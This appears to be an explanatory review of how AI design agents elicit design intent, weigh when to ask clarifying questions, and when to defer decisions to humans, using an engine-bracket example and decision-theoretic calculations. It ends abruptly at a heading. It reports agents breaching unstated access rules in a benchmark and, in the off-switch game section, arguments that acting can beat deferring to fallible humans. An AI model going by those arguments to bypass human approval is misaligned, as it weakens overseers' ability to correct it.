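# How AI systems elicit design intent, present tradeoffs and decide when to ask for human help

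## What design intent is and why AI systems miss it

Engineers and programmers now give AI systems whole design tasks, from machine parts to software features. They seldom state everything that matters to the result, and some of it is still undecided when the work begins. The AI system has to find out the rest, guess it, or leave it to a person. Fields that study how it should do this include decision theory, human-computer interaction, and requirements engineering, which is decades older than today's AI design tools.

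In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked mechanical engineers to design a bracket that holds a ship's engine. The brief states the force the bracket has to hold. A starter file fixes the bolt holes and the outer dimensions, and the part should be as light as possible. The engineer enters all this into a feature of the CAD program Fusion 360, marks any regions that must stay free of material, and starts a solver, which computes around twenty candidate shapes. The brief does not mention clear space around the bolts. If the engineer does not think to mark it, the solver can put metal there and produce a bracket that is light and strong but leaves no room for a mechanic's socket wrench.

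Design intent is what people want a design to achieve, within which limits and for what reasons, whether or not anyone has written it down. A requirement is a stated condition that the finished design must meet. For this bracket, the force and the outer dimensions were requirements. The intent also included letting a mechanic reach the bolts with a wrench, but nobody stated that as a requirement.

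That makes the bracket an underspecified task, which means its description leaves open, or contradicts itself on, something that changes the right result. Every brief leaves thousands of details open, but most of them don't affect whether the result is right. For example, any radius will do on a corner that carries no load. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, calls such details "underconstrained". Any reasonable choice satisfies the user, so a system can fill in a default.

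"Will anyone need to reach these bolts with a tool once the engine is in place?" is a clarifying question, which an AI system asks a person to get information it lacks. If the answer is yes, the space around the bolts must stay clear. That rules out some shapes, so the lightest bracket still allowed may well be heavier than before. The engineer then faces a tradeoff between weight and access, a choice in which doing better on one goal means doing worse on the other. If the engineer accepts a few extra grams so that the mechanic can reach the bolts, a record of that reason and of the lighter shape the engineer turned down is called design rationale.

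The solver in this example uses only the parameters an engineer enters. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a CAD program. It could read the brief, set the parameters, run the solver and choose a design. The agent would then be responsible for marking the clear space, and if it forgot, the engineer might never open the screen that would show the omission.

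### An old problem in engineering

Requirements elicitation is the established practice of drawing out what customers, users and others need from a product, through interviews, workshops, observation and prototypes. Practitioners prefer "elicitation" to "gathering" because the requirements are not already there to be collected. In 1992, Michael Christel and Kyo Kang catalogued the difficulties for software: clients define the system's boundary poorly, are unsure what they need, leave out what they think is obvious, and change their minds.

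Acker and Stergiou (2026), writing for Autodesk Research, describe this problem in mechanical design. Useful information about force may be in a customer brief, about durability in a test report, and about cleaning in a conversation, and engineers have to put it together. A visible size target gets attention while a serviceability issue stays implicit, as with the bracket. Their essay draws on experience and reports no measurements, but it sensibly suggests that AI systems separate what is known, what is inferred, and what still needs clarification. Polished requirement text that blurs the three makes the problem worse.

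Language models can conduct a passable requirements interview. In 33 simulated interviews, the chatbot in *LLMREI* (2025) made about as many errors as human interviewers do. But whether an interview helps depends on what information is missing and whether anyone in the conversation has it.

### Four gaps between the brief and the intent

If the brief had left out the load, the problem would simply be missing information, which is the easy case. The solver cannot run without a force, so the omission would be obvious, and the engineer could look up the number in response to a single question.

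Conflicting statements are nearly as easy to resolve when one of them is a mistake. If the text gives one load and the drawing another, a system that compares the two can detect the mismatch without any knowledge of ships, and the engineer can say which figure is right. Other conflicts are really tradeoffs. "As light as possible" and "must survive any sea" cannot both be met literally, and no document contains the answer. A question can still reveal the conflict, but somebody then has to decide how to balance the two.

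Missing information is harder to notice when the work can continue without it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred the goal, context or constraints in 48 software tasks, then tested five models on them, each in four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's context and tools). With a full description, agents finished 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. With the goal missing, they finished only 13.8%, in part because some stopped to ask. With a constraint missing, they finished 77.5%, slightly more than with the full description, but kept to the constraints in 4.7%.

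The 4.7% compliance rate shows how rarely an agent stays within an unstated limit by luck, not how careless agents are. The constraints were mostly permissions and access rules, the test environment made forbidden tools available, and the scoring held agents to rules nobody had shown them. The completion rate shows that nothing about a run reveals the breach. The agents also made few requests, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to all of them would have raised compliance only to 9.4%. The same problem occurs with the bracket, where the solver stops if the load is missing but delivers a part that looks finished if a clearance is missing.

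The clearance also illustrates a different kind of gap, in which the engineer knows something but does not think to say it. Any mechanical engineer knows that a socket needs room and would agree immediately if someone mentioned it. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) calls such tacit knowledge "unknown knowns", which people leave unsaid because they do not realise they have it or cannot easily put it into words. An engineer who is asked whether there is anything else will sincerely say no. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, lists such generic questions among three common failures to clarify. The others are silently assuming an answer, which is the most frequent failure when the agent has a single turn, and inventing a constraint that nobody set.

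A question that closes this gap has to name what is missing, so the asker must already suspect it. In the bracket study, a human operator posing as an AI assistant asked one designer how the bolt clearances would affect assembly and servicing. The designer looked at the preview, saw that a socket would not fit, and went back to mark more clear space. But the operator's instructions had already named bolt clearances as something the brief left out, so the operator did not have to do the hardest part, which is noticing the omission.

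*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* doubts that a language model could supply the suspicion by itself, because needs that nobody speaks or writes down are scarce in training data, and models answer poorly where data is scarce. This seems too pessimistic for sockets, since maintenance manuals discuss tool access at length, but it is more convincing for local facts, such as a pipe that blocks one side of this particular engine room. There is some evidence that models can at least make good guesses. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) had a model infer unstated requirements from interview transcripts, and domain experts saw useful automation or time savings in an average of 75% of those requirements. A useful requirement is not necessarily a needed one, but usefulness may be enough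 of a test for deciding what to ask about.

The last gap is a preference that the engineer has not formed yet. Suppose the solver returns two brackets, a plain machined one and a printed one that weighs a fifth less but that the shipyard could not repair. Before seeing them, the engineer may have no view on how much weight repairability is worth, in which case no question could reveal one. *DimSteer* (2026) reports the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people often form their preferences on the spot, from the options and tradeoffs in front of them.

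Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, where 12 people used AI-generated software interfaces with small marks showing where something could be different. Participants rated 169 preferences and reported that 63% had first occurred to them when they saw a mark. These are self-reports about screen layouts, and the marks were meant to prompt new preferences, so the percentage will not carry over to brackets. In earlier interviews for the same work, a polished look discouraged people from asking for changes because the design seemed settled. That finding is more likely to carry over, since a smoothly rendered CAD part might well have the same effect.

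*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formally models this gap. It treats a person's intent as a set of conditions that grows during a conversation. The person can state only the conditions already in the set, and a new one enters when the system's reply names it or shows an example of it. Someone who has only thought as far as "an animal" can't yet answer "What kind of animal?", but a drawing of a dog may help them realize they wanted a pet. The researchers tested language models with simulated users built on this model. When instructed to help users discover their intent, one language model mostly asked clarifying questions. On drawing tasks, it uncovered less with the instructions than without them (40.0% against 45.6%). Another offered concrete options and did better with the instructions than without them. The researchers had built the simulated users so that they could not answer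 open questions, so the result illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

Ram and colleagues found that some systems ask questions to recover an answer the user already holds, while others ask very similar questions to help the user work one out. An AI system that confuses the two can record its own guess as the user's intent. If it proposes "minimum weight, repairability unimportant" and asks for confirmation, an engineer with a firm view will correct it, but one with no view may just click yes. Systems also miss some preferences because they don't ask about them. The AI interviewers tested in *ReqElicitGym* (2026) drew out a moderate share of unstated functional needs and almost none of the unstated wishes about visual style.

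### Problems that take shape during the work

"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), by the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber, gives the classic argument against trying to capture design intent with a longer questionnaire at the start. It distinguishes "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, from "wicked" ones, such as deciding where to put a freeway. Unlike a tame problem, a wicked one has no complete statement, and whoever works on it can't tell when it is solved.

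They argue that what a planner needs to know depends on which solution the planner is considering. A tunnel raises questions about groundwater and a viaduct raises questions about noise, but nobody would think to ask either before the idea came up. Listing every question at the outset would therefore require a list of every possible solution. So the textbook sequence of understanding the problem, gathering information, analysing it and then solving the problem doesn't work, because understanding the problem and solving it are the same activity.

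Designing an engine bracket is a much tamer problem than planning a freeway. A stress analysis settles whether the bracket will hold, and an engineer can easily discard a bad version on the screen, whereas Rittel and Webber held that every real attempt at a wicked problem leaves traces that nobody can undo. But part of their argument still applies, because whether the shipyard can repair a printed part becomes a question only once somebody considers printing it. von Hippel and von Krogh make a related claim about informal problem solving, where people often discover a need and its solution together, without having formulated the problem first. Some needs appear even later. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) starts from the observation that production machines that ran very well in the development laboratory promptly fail in the place they were built for.

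Asking early still makes sense, because the load and the bolt pattern are known on the first day, and in the bracket study a wrong entry meant another half-hour run of the solver. But if Rittel and Webber are right, the first round of questions should not be treated as complete. Gmeiner and colleagues point out that generative design tools push engineers towards this mistake by requiring every criterion up front as a parameter, whereas an engineer modelling by hand would build something, test it, look at it and revise. An AI system that followed Rittel and Webber's argument would ask about settled facts first, show a rough candidate soon, and ask again when the candidate raised something new.

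### Four jobs for an AI collaborator

An AI system that designs with an engineer has to do more than close the gaps. It has to find out the intent and then confirm it, because a wrong inference about the wrench looks just like a right one until somebody checks. It has to show tradeoffs, so that the engineer can compare the lighter bracket with the one that has room for the socket and see the disadvantages of each. It has to give reasons, or the next engineer may fill the odd-looking hollow by the bolts to stiffen the part. It also has to judge when to ask a clarifying question and continue deciding with the answer, and when to defer, which means leaving the decision to a person. A system can do one of these jobs well and another badly, for instance by clearly justifying a decision it should have left to the engineer.

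The evidence on these jobs comes in several kinds, which support different conclusions. Theoretical models can be used to calculate when the benefit of asking a question outweighs the burden, but the calculation depends on assumed values and probabilities. Experiments with people can show that a way of asking or explaining changes what they design, though usually for a small group over a few hours. Simulated users are language models that are given the full requirements and answer in a person's place. They make thousands of trials practical, but most have every answer ready, so they don't test how an agent handles preferences a person hasn't yet formed. Benchmarks compare agents on equal terms, but only on gaps that the benchmark makers planted. A prototype proves that something can be built. Usage records show how often agents stop to ask in real work and how often people interrupt them,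 but seldom whether the design was any good. Interviews and surveys record what people who delegate design work want and worry about, which may not match what they do when they work.

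## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

If an agent asked the engineer about every detail the brief leaves open, the engineer would soon stop answering, and most of the answers would make no difference to the design. The agent can use decision theory to pick out the useful questions. For each question, it estimates how much better a result it can expect with the answer than without it, then subtracts the burden of asking.

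### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early version of this calculation for user interfaces, developed at Microsoft Research for LookOut, a program that worked on top of the Outlook email and calendar software. When someone opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

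Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Opening the calendar is helpful if the user wanted an appointment and annoying otherwise. If p is the probability that the user wants one, the expected utility of opening the calendar is

p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

The same formula works for asking and for doing nothing, with different utilities. An unwanted question annoys people less than an unwanted calendar window, but asking is slower than opening the window for someone who wanted it. So LookOut normally has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

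The thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window is then worse, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if no help comes. LookOut had default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed probability threshold is not optimal in general. Two actions that a user is equally likely to want can do different amounts of damage when unwanted.

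### How to value an answer

LookOut asked one kind of question and could expect a reliable reply, but a design agent has many possible questions, and some of the answers will be wrong. The general method for handling this dates from the 1960s, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents.

The agent starts with a list of things the user might want and gives each a probability. This is its belief, b. For each action a that it could take, it averages how well the action would turn out across the possible intents, which gives the expected utility EU(a | b). If it had to act immediately it would take the best action, so the value of acting now is

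V(b) = the maximum of EU(a | b) over all actions a

Now suppose it asks question q first. For each possible answer y, the agent works out what it would then believe, written b_y, and what the best action would be under that belief. It weights these by how likely each answer is:

V_post(b, q) = the sum over answers y of p(y | q, b) × V(b_y)

The value of information is how much better the expected result becomes if the agent gets the answer before acting:

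VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

Finally, it subtracts c, the cost of asking. The agent asks whichever question has the highest net value, updates its belief, and repeats. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

In the engine bracket example from the previous section, suppose the agent puts the probability that a mechanic will need wrench clearance at 0.3. It can produce a variant with clear space around the bolts or one without, and either wrong choice would take 10 hours to rework. Asking a question takes half an hour. If the agent leaves the clearance out, its expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours. If it includes the clearance, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7 hours. So if it doesn't ask, it should leave the clearance out.

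An engineer who always answers correctly brings that loss to zero. The answer saves 3 hours, or 2.5 after the cost of the question.

Engineers are sometimes wrong about what a mechanic needs, so suppose the engineer's answer is right 90% of the time. The engineer can say yes correctly, when the mechanic needs clearance (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or wrongly, when the mechanic doesn't (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). The total probability of a yes is therefore 0.34, and the probability that the mechanic needs clearance rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, after a yes. The agent then switches to the variant with clearance. After a no, the probability falls to about 0.05, and the agent leaves the clearance out. The agent still picks the wrong variant 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 1 hour, which is 2 hours less than without the answer.

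At 70% accuracy, the answer saves no time. A true yes and a mistaken yes are now equally likely (0.3 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.3 are both 0.21), so a yes raises the probability only to 0.5. Each variant then has an expected loss of 5 hours, and the agent gains nothing by switching. After a no, it keeps its original plan. Either way, the question wastes half an hour of the engineer's time. With these numbers, asking saves more time than it takes only if the engineer is right more than 75% of the time.

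The same calculation gives Horvitz's two thresholds. If answers are always correct, the agent should ask when the probability that the mechanic needs clearance is between 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range, the expected loss from guessing is less than the half hour the question takes.

### Answers that change no action

The 70% answer carried information, since a yes moved the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, but it was worthless because it never led to a better choice of bracket. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explains why this holds generally. Before the agent hears the answer, the beliefs it might end up with average out to its current belief. If it would take the same action after every answer, its expected result therefore stays the same. Hearing the answer can raise the expected result only if some answer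 would change the action. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect to lose by hearing an answer, apart from the cost of asking, because it is free to ignore the answer.

Many systems instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce the agent's uncertainty most, and keep asking until the uncertainty is low enough. This takes no account of the stakes. Suppose that including unneeded clearance wastes only 1 hour instead of 10, because it just adds a few grams. The agent is as uncertain as before, but now it should include the clearance to be safe. Its expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 hours, which is the most an answer could save. If the unneeded clearance wasted only half an hour, even a perfect answer would save just 0.35 hours, and the question wouldn't be worth asking.

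Tang and colleagues note that this simple version leaves out two things. An answer can permit the agent to do something it wasn't allowed to do before, which matters even if the agent learns nothing new about the design. A question can also have some value as a courtesy or a commitment. Leaving the whole decision to the engineer is another option, and it needs its own theory.

### What an interruption costs

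The half hour in the bracket example combines several burdens. Tang and colleagues separate the burden of being interrupted from the burden of the question itself. An engineer in the middle of a stress analysis can answer a yes-or-no question in seconds, but may need much longer to get back into the analysis. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on when agents should ask during long tasks, draws on older research on interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that an interruption's effect on a task depends on its timing, and Mark and colleagues measured in 2008 how hard it is for people to recover from badly timed ones.

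LookOut used a simple model to time its offers of help. Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point where the delay levelled off, so LookOut based its wait before offering help on the message's length. If the user ignored the offer, it disappeared after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

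The recent language-model methods are cruder about this. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, whether it is the first or the tenth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the penalty on length. The user sets a limit on the words to read and write per message, and the method penalizes only messages that exceed it. Both methods apply the same penalty whether the person is idle or an hour from a deadline.

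One answer can sometimes inform several decisions, which makes it easier to justify asking the question. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user whose preferences are related, so that one answer helps the system guess the rest. Depending on how closely the preferences are related, the best policy may be to ask nothing or to ask one or more questions. For the bracket, the answer to "Will the crew service this engine at sea?" would tell the agent something about wrench access, and probably also about spare parts and whether a printed part is acceptable.

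### Letting a language model do the calculation

The bracket example supplied the probabilities and costs, but a real agent has to obtain them. In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model estimates how likely each possible intent is, proposes a few questions, predicts how a user with each intent would answer, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. The method then applies the arithmetic above. It requires no training, but it needs a cost per question and a utility for each outcome.

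They tested the value-of-information method on four tasks. In two guessing games, the model identified one of 100 animals or diagnosed one of 15 diseases, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In the third task it chose a flight for a user with hidden preferences, and in the fourth it shopped online from a request that left out details. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. By their count, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4 on the flight task, it averaged 1.5 questions and earned the same reward as always asking four.

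Two games presented as a case study show how stakes affect the decision to keep asking. Each question carries the same penalty in both games. In the diagnosis game, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions, with 90% confidence in the wrong disease, while the value-of-information method asked thirteen and found the right one. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions, with 55% confidence in the right animal, while the confidence rule went on to seventeen. The games were chosen to make this point, so they explain the mechanism but don't show how often it helps.

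The results get worse as questions cost more. On the combined guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat the best alternative by 1.36 points when a question cost 0.05, but trailed it by 0.90 when a question cost 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, since it can always choose not to ask. So the model was probably overestimating the value of its questions. Picking the best of several rough estimates makes this more likely, because the highest estimate is often the one with the largest upward error. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonable for animals but less reliable for diseases. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids the problem by having a solver compute how much each missing fact could change the best plan,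 but a working agent doesn't have the true answers needed for that calculation.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the option of acting first and letting the other person correct the result, which designers do all the time. Suppose the engineer looks at a preview before anyone makes the bracket, and fixing a missing clearance takes another half-hour run of the solver. If the agent leaves the clearance out, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours. That's less than the half hour a question takes, so the agent should show the draft without asking.

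This depends on the engineer noticing the missing clearance. If the engineer overlooks it one time in five, and the mistake then wastes the full 10 hours, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.72 hours, and the agent should ask after all. In the interviews for *Elicitive User Interfaces*, a polished look discouraged people from asking for changes, so one in five may not be too pessimistic for a well-rendered part.

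The REVOIR method has a language model guess five possible intents, weigh them against the conversation, and simulate the user's answers to questions and corrections to drafts. One test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several versions, with a language model as the user. With a small Llama model, answering immediately scored 0.49 out of 1. REVOIR reached 0.55 with between five and six questions. A variant that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer than three questions and relied on corrections for the rest. For the other methods, the total number of questions and corrections increased.

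The gap was larger on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had profiles of other users as examples. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the profiles, REVOIR satisfied about 50%. An agent that always asked did about as well but asked eleven times as many questions.

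An agent still needs to calculate whether a question is worth asking, even when it reasons for longer. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning effort, it asked very few questions and its answers improved only a little. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actor from every version of the film instead of asking which one the user meant. It outscored all the methods that asked, because the scoring didn't penalize answers that covered several interpretations. A design agent could similarly deliver both variants of the bracket, which would require a second solver run and some of the engineer's time to choose between them.

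Both methods look only one question ahead, which can make them stop too soon. Suppose two engineers each answer correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. One answer alone is worth nothing, so an agent that looks one step ahead would act immediately. But if the agent asks the second engineer whenever the first says yes, two yeses raise the probability to 0.7, and it should then include the clearance. On average, this plan saves 0.84 hours, more than the 0.71 hours spent asking.

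### Searching the records instead

The engineer may not be the only source for the clearance, which could also be in the engine maker's maintenance manual or the drawings for an earlier ship. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search for a missing requirement as well as ask about it.

Let p now stand for the probability that the records contain the answer at all, and α for the probability that one search finds it if it's there. After k failed searches, there are two possibilities. Either the records never had the answer, which has probability 1 − p, or they have it and the agent missed it k times, which has probability p(1−α)^k. The second divided by the sum of the two is the probability that the answer is still there to find. Multiplying by α gives the chance that the next search succeeds:

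q(k) = pα(1−α)^k / (1 − p + p(1−α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one failure the chance is 0.21, and after two it's 0.14.

For the bracket, a successful search avoids a question that would take half an hour. If delay does no harm and the engineer's answers are perfect, the first search is worth up to 0.30 × 30 = 9 minutes, the second about 6 and the third about 4. So if each search uses the equivalent of 5 minutes, the agent should search twice and then ask.

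Waiting usually does cost something, and the engineer isn't always there. In the model, time runs in periods. An unfinished task costs w per period, a search costs c, and the person is available in any given period with probability a. Notifying the person has one cost and getting the answer has another, η. An agent that has sent its question and has nothing else to do should keep searching while the person is away as long as

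q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the bracketed amount, which is the cost of the answer plus an average wait of 1/a periods. In an example with w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. If the cost of notifying the person is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If that cost is 8, it should ask only after three searches have failed.

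Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time waiting for an answer, so it should search first if a search looks promising. An agent that still has to set up the loads and the bolt pattern can do that while it waits, whereas a search would take time away from that work.

In one example, the records have a 50% chance of holding the answer, and a single search settles whether they do. If the agent has no other work, it should search first, and the person answers half the time. If it has one unit of work left, it should ask immediately, then work if the person is available and search if not, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer. Under this plan, the person answers 75% of the time. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human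 answers under the best plan in at least 88% of the settings tested. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily using people's time badly.

### Several agents, one person

An engineer might have one agent working on the bracket, another on a pipe support and a third on a cover plate. If all three have questions, the others wait while the engineer answers one. Wang and colleagues prove that no score computed for each task separately can always give the right order. For example, the engineer can't always get the right order by scoring each question on how urgent it is and how likely the agent is to find the answer without help, then taking the highest score first.

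They show this with three tasks, where the person answers one question per period. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and its answer isn't in the records. With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, for a total expected cost of 6.100, against 6.135 for answering B first. Adding C reverses the order of A and B. Answering B first then has an expected cost of 7.360, against 7.650 for answering A first, because A's agent can search while the person answers B. The agent finds the answer 75% of the time, which frees the person to answer C. The differences are small, so a ranking may still be good enough in practice.

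A computer can solve the whole problem exactly only for a few tasks, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates the solution from smaller problems. It computes the lowest expected cost of each task if that task had a person to itself, and of each pair of tasks if the two shared one person. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's cost minus the two single-task costs. For example, if the person is available half the time and two agents with delay costs of 4 and 1 can only wait, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding up the single-task costs and the extra costs for all pairs. In each period it chooses the searches, work and question that minimise the immediate cost plus that estimate.

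On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case. It cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Most of that advantage comes from properly weighing search against asking for each task. A version without the pair prices, which treats each agent as if it had the person to itself, still averaged only 1.24% above the optimum. The prices matter more when many agents compete for one person. In simulations with 48 tasks, they reduced the cost by a further 12%.

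Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. The agents made all 640 choices correctly. When searches were expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the pair prices saved 11% on average, but there were only ten sets of tasks and the saving varied widely among them. When searches were just as expensive but the person was always available, the pair prices saved nothing, and always asking did just as well. The policy determined when the agents asked, so the experiment didn't test whether they could judge that themselves.

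### When the assumptions fail

These calculations depend on the agent's probability estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance that a mechanic needs clearance is 0.3 but the agent estimates 0.03. It then expects to lose only 0.3 hours by guessing, so it doesn't ask. Guessing actually loses 3 hours on average, while a question would have taken half an hour. If the true chance is 0.03 and the agent estimates 0.3, it asks and wastes about 12 minutes on average. With stakes like these, overconfidence loses more time than underconfidence. Wang and colleagues tested milder errors, such as halving the estimated chance that the records hold the answer. The average gap from the optimum stayed below 1%, but in the worst case it reached 10%. When the policy underestimated how often the person was available, the simpler version without pair prices did better.

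Their model also assumes that people and records always give correct answers, and it doesn't let an agent act on its best guess, the option that the bracket example started with. The guarantee that an answer can't hurt holds only if the agent knows how reliable the answer is, so an agent that wrongly trusts answers can do worse by asking. If the engineer is right 60% of the time and the agent always follows the answer, it loses 4.5 hours on average, including the half hour for the question, compared with 3 hours if it doesn't ask.

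Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a related problem by having the simulated user give unhelpful replies, such as "I don't remember exactly," to a fifth of REVOIR's questions. REVOIR's advantage mostly held. But an agent can recognize that such a reply is useless and continue as before. A confident wrong answer is more dangerous, and so is a yes from an engineer who has no opinion and just wants to move on.

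The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the list of possible intents includes the true one. Dong and colleagues gave their agents the full list of animals and diseases, but a design agent has no such list. If wrench clearance isn't on the agent's list, its probability is effectively zero, and so is the calculated value of asking about it. In the bracket study, that item came from the operator's instructions. REVOIR has a language model write the list and revise it after each reply, so a missing intent can be added later, but only if the model generates it or the user mentions it.

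Even a complete list wouldn't include a preference that the engineer hasn't formed. In REVOIR's model, the user's intent is fixed before the conversation starts, and the conversation only reveals it. That model doesn't fit an engineer who hasn't decided how many extra grams they would accept to make a part repairable, and a question that makes them think about it may change what they want.

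## Theory: when to leave a decision to the human

An agent that asks whether a mechanic will need to reach the bolts still chooses the bracket itself, and it can ignore an answer it has reason to doubt. An agent that defers proposes a bracket, waits for the engineer to approve or reject it, and follows that decision. When to defer therefore depends on who is more likely to choose well and how much damage a wrong choice does, as well as on the value of an answer.

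### Assistance games

Much of the theory builds on a model now usually called an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined. A human and an AI system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the current state, a_H is the human's action and a_R is the AI system's. Only the human knows θ, which describes what they want. For the bracket, θ could be the number of extra grams the engineer would accept to make the bolts easier to reach. The AI system starts with a probability for each value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

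The human and the AI system share the reward, so the human gains by teaching and the AI system gains by learning. In one example, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.55 to the human and a staple 0.45. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot might then conclude that paperclips are far more valuable and make 90, worth 49.5. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.1 on their own items and gains 0.5 on the robot's. A design agent therefore shouldn't assume that an engineer's sketch is the best design the engineer could produce, since the engineer may have drawn it to show the agent what they want.

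For years, researchers could solve these games only when θ had about ten possible values. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where θ could be any of more than 10^400 houses. A simulated player finished 71% of a house in 200 building actions alone, and 80% in 158 actions with the assistant. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest.

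Assistance games, like REVOIR, assume that the human knows the objective from the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies these games and keeps that assumption.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces deferral to a single decision. The AI system can carry out an action, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. For a design agent, being switched off can mean that the engineer rejects a change and leaves the design as it was, an outcome with a value of 0.

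Suppose a change is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the agent makes the change, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to an engineer who never makes mistakes, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the engineer approves good changes and rejects bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than acting or stopping, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the agent is 99% sure the change is good, deferring still helps, but the gain is only 0.1, and the disruption to the engineer could easily outweigh it.

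Now suppose the engineer makes the wrong decision with probability e. They approve a good change with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2, the value of acting, when e = 0.4, so deferring is worse than acting if the engineer is wrong more than 40% of the time.

If the engineer is wrong half the time, deferring yields 1. An agent that asked for the engineer's opinion but kept the decision would learn nothing from it, make the change and get 2. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses this difference to criticise the usual argument for deferral. Free information doesn't lower an agent's expected payoff if the agent can ignore it, but an agent that defers can no longer do so.

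Errors may also depend on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who approves an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means less reliable decisions. With β = 5, the human wrongly rejects a change worth 10 about 12% of the time and a change worth 2 about 40% of the time. Under this model, an agent could trust engineers most on the decisions that matter most. However, the model probably overstates how reliable human reviewers are, because the wrench clearance matters a great deal and is easy to overlook.

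### Misplaced certainty

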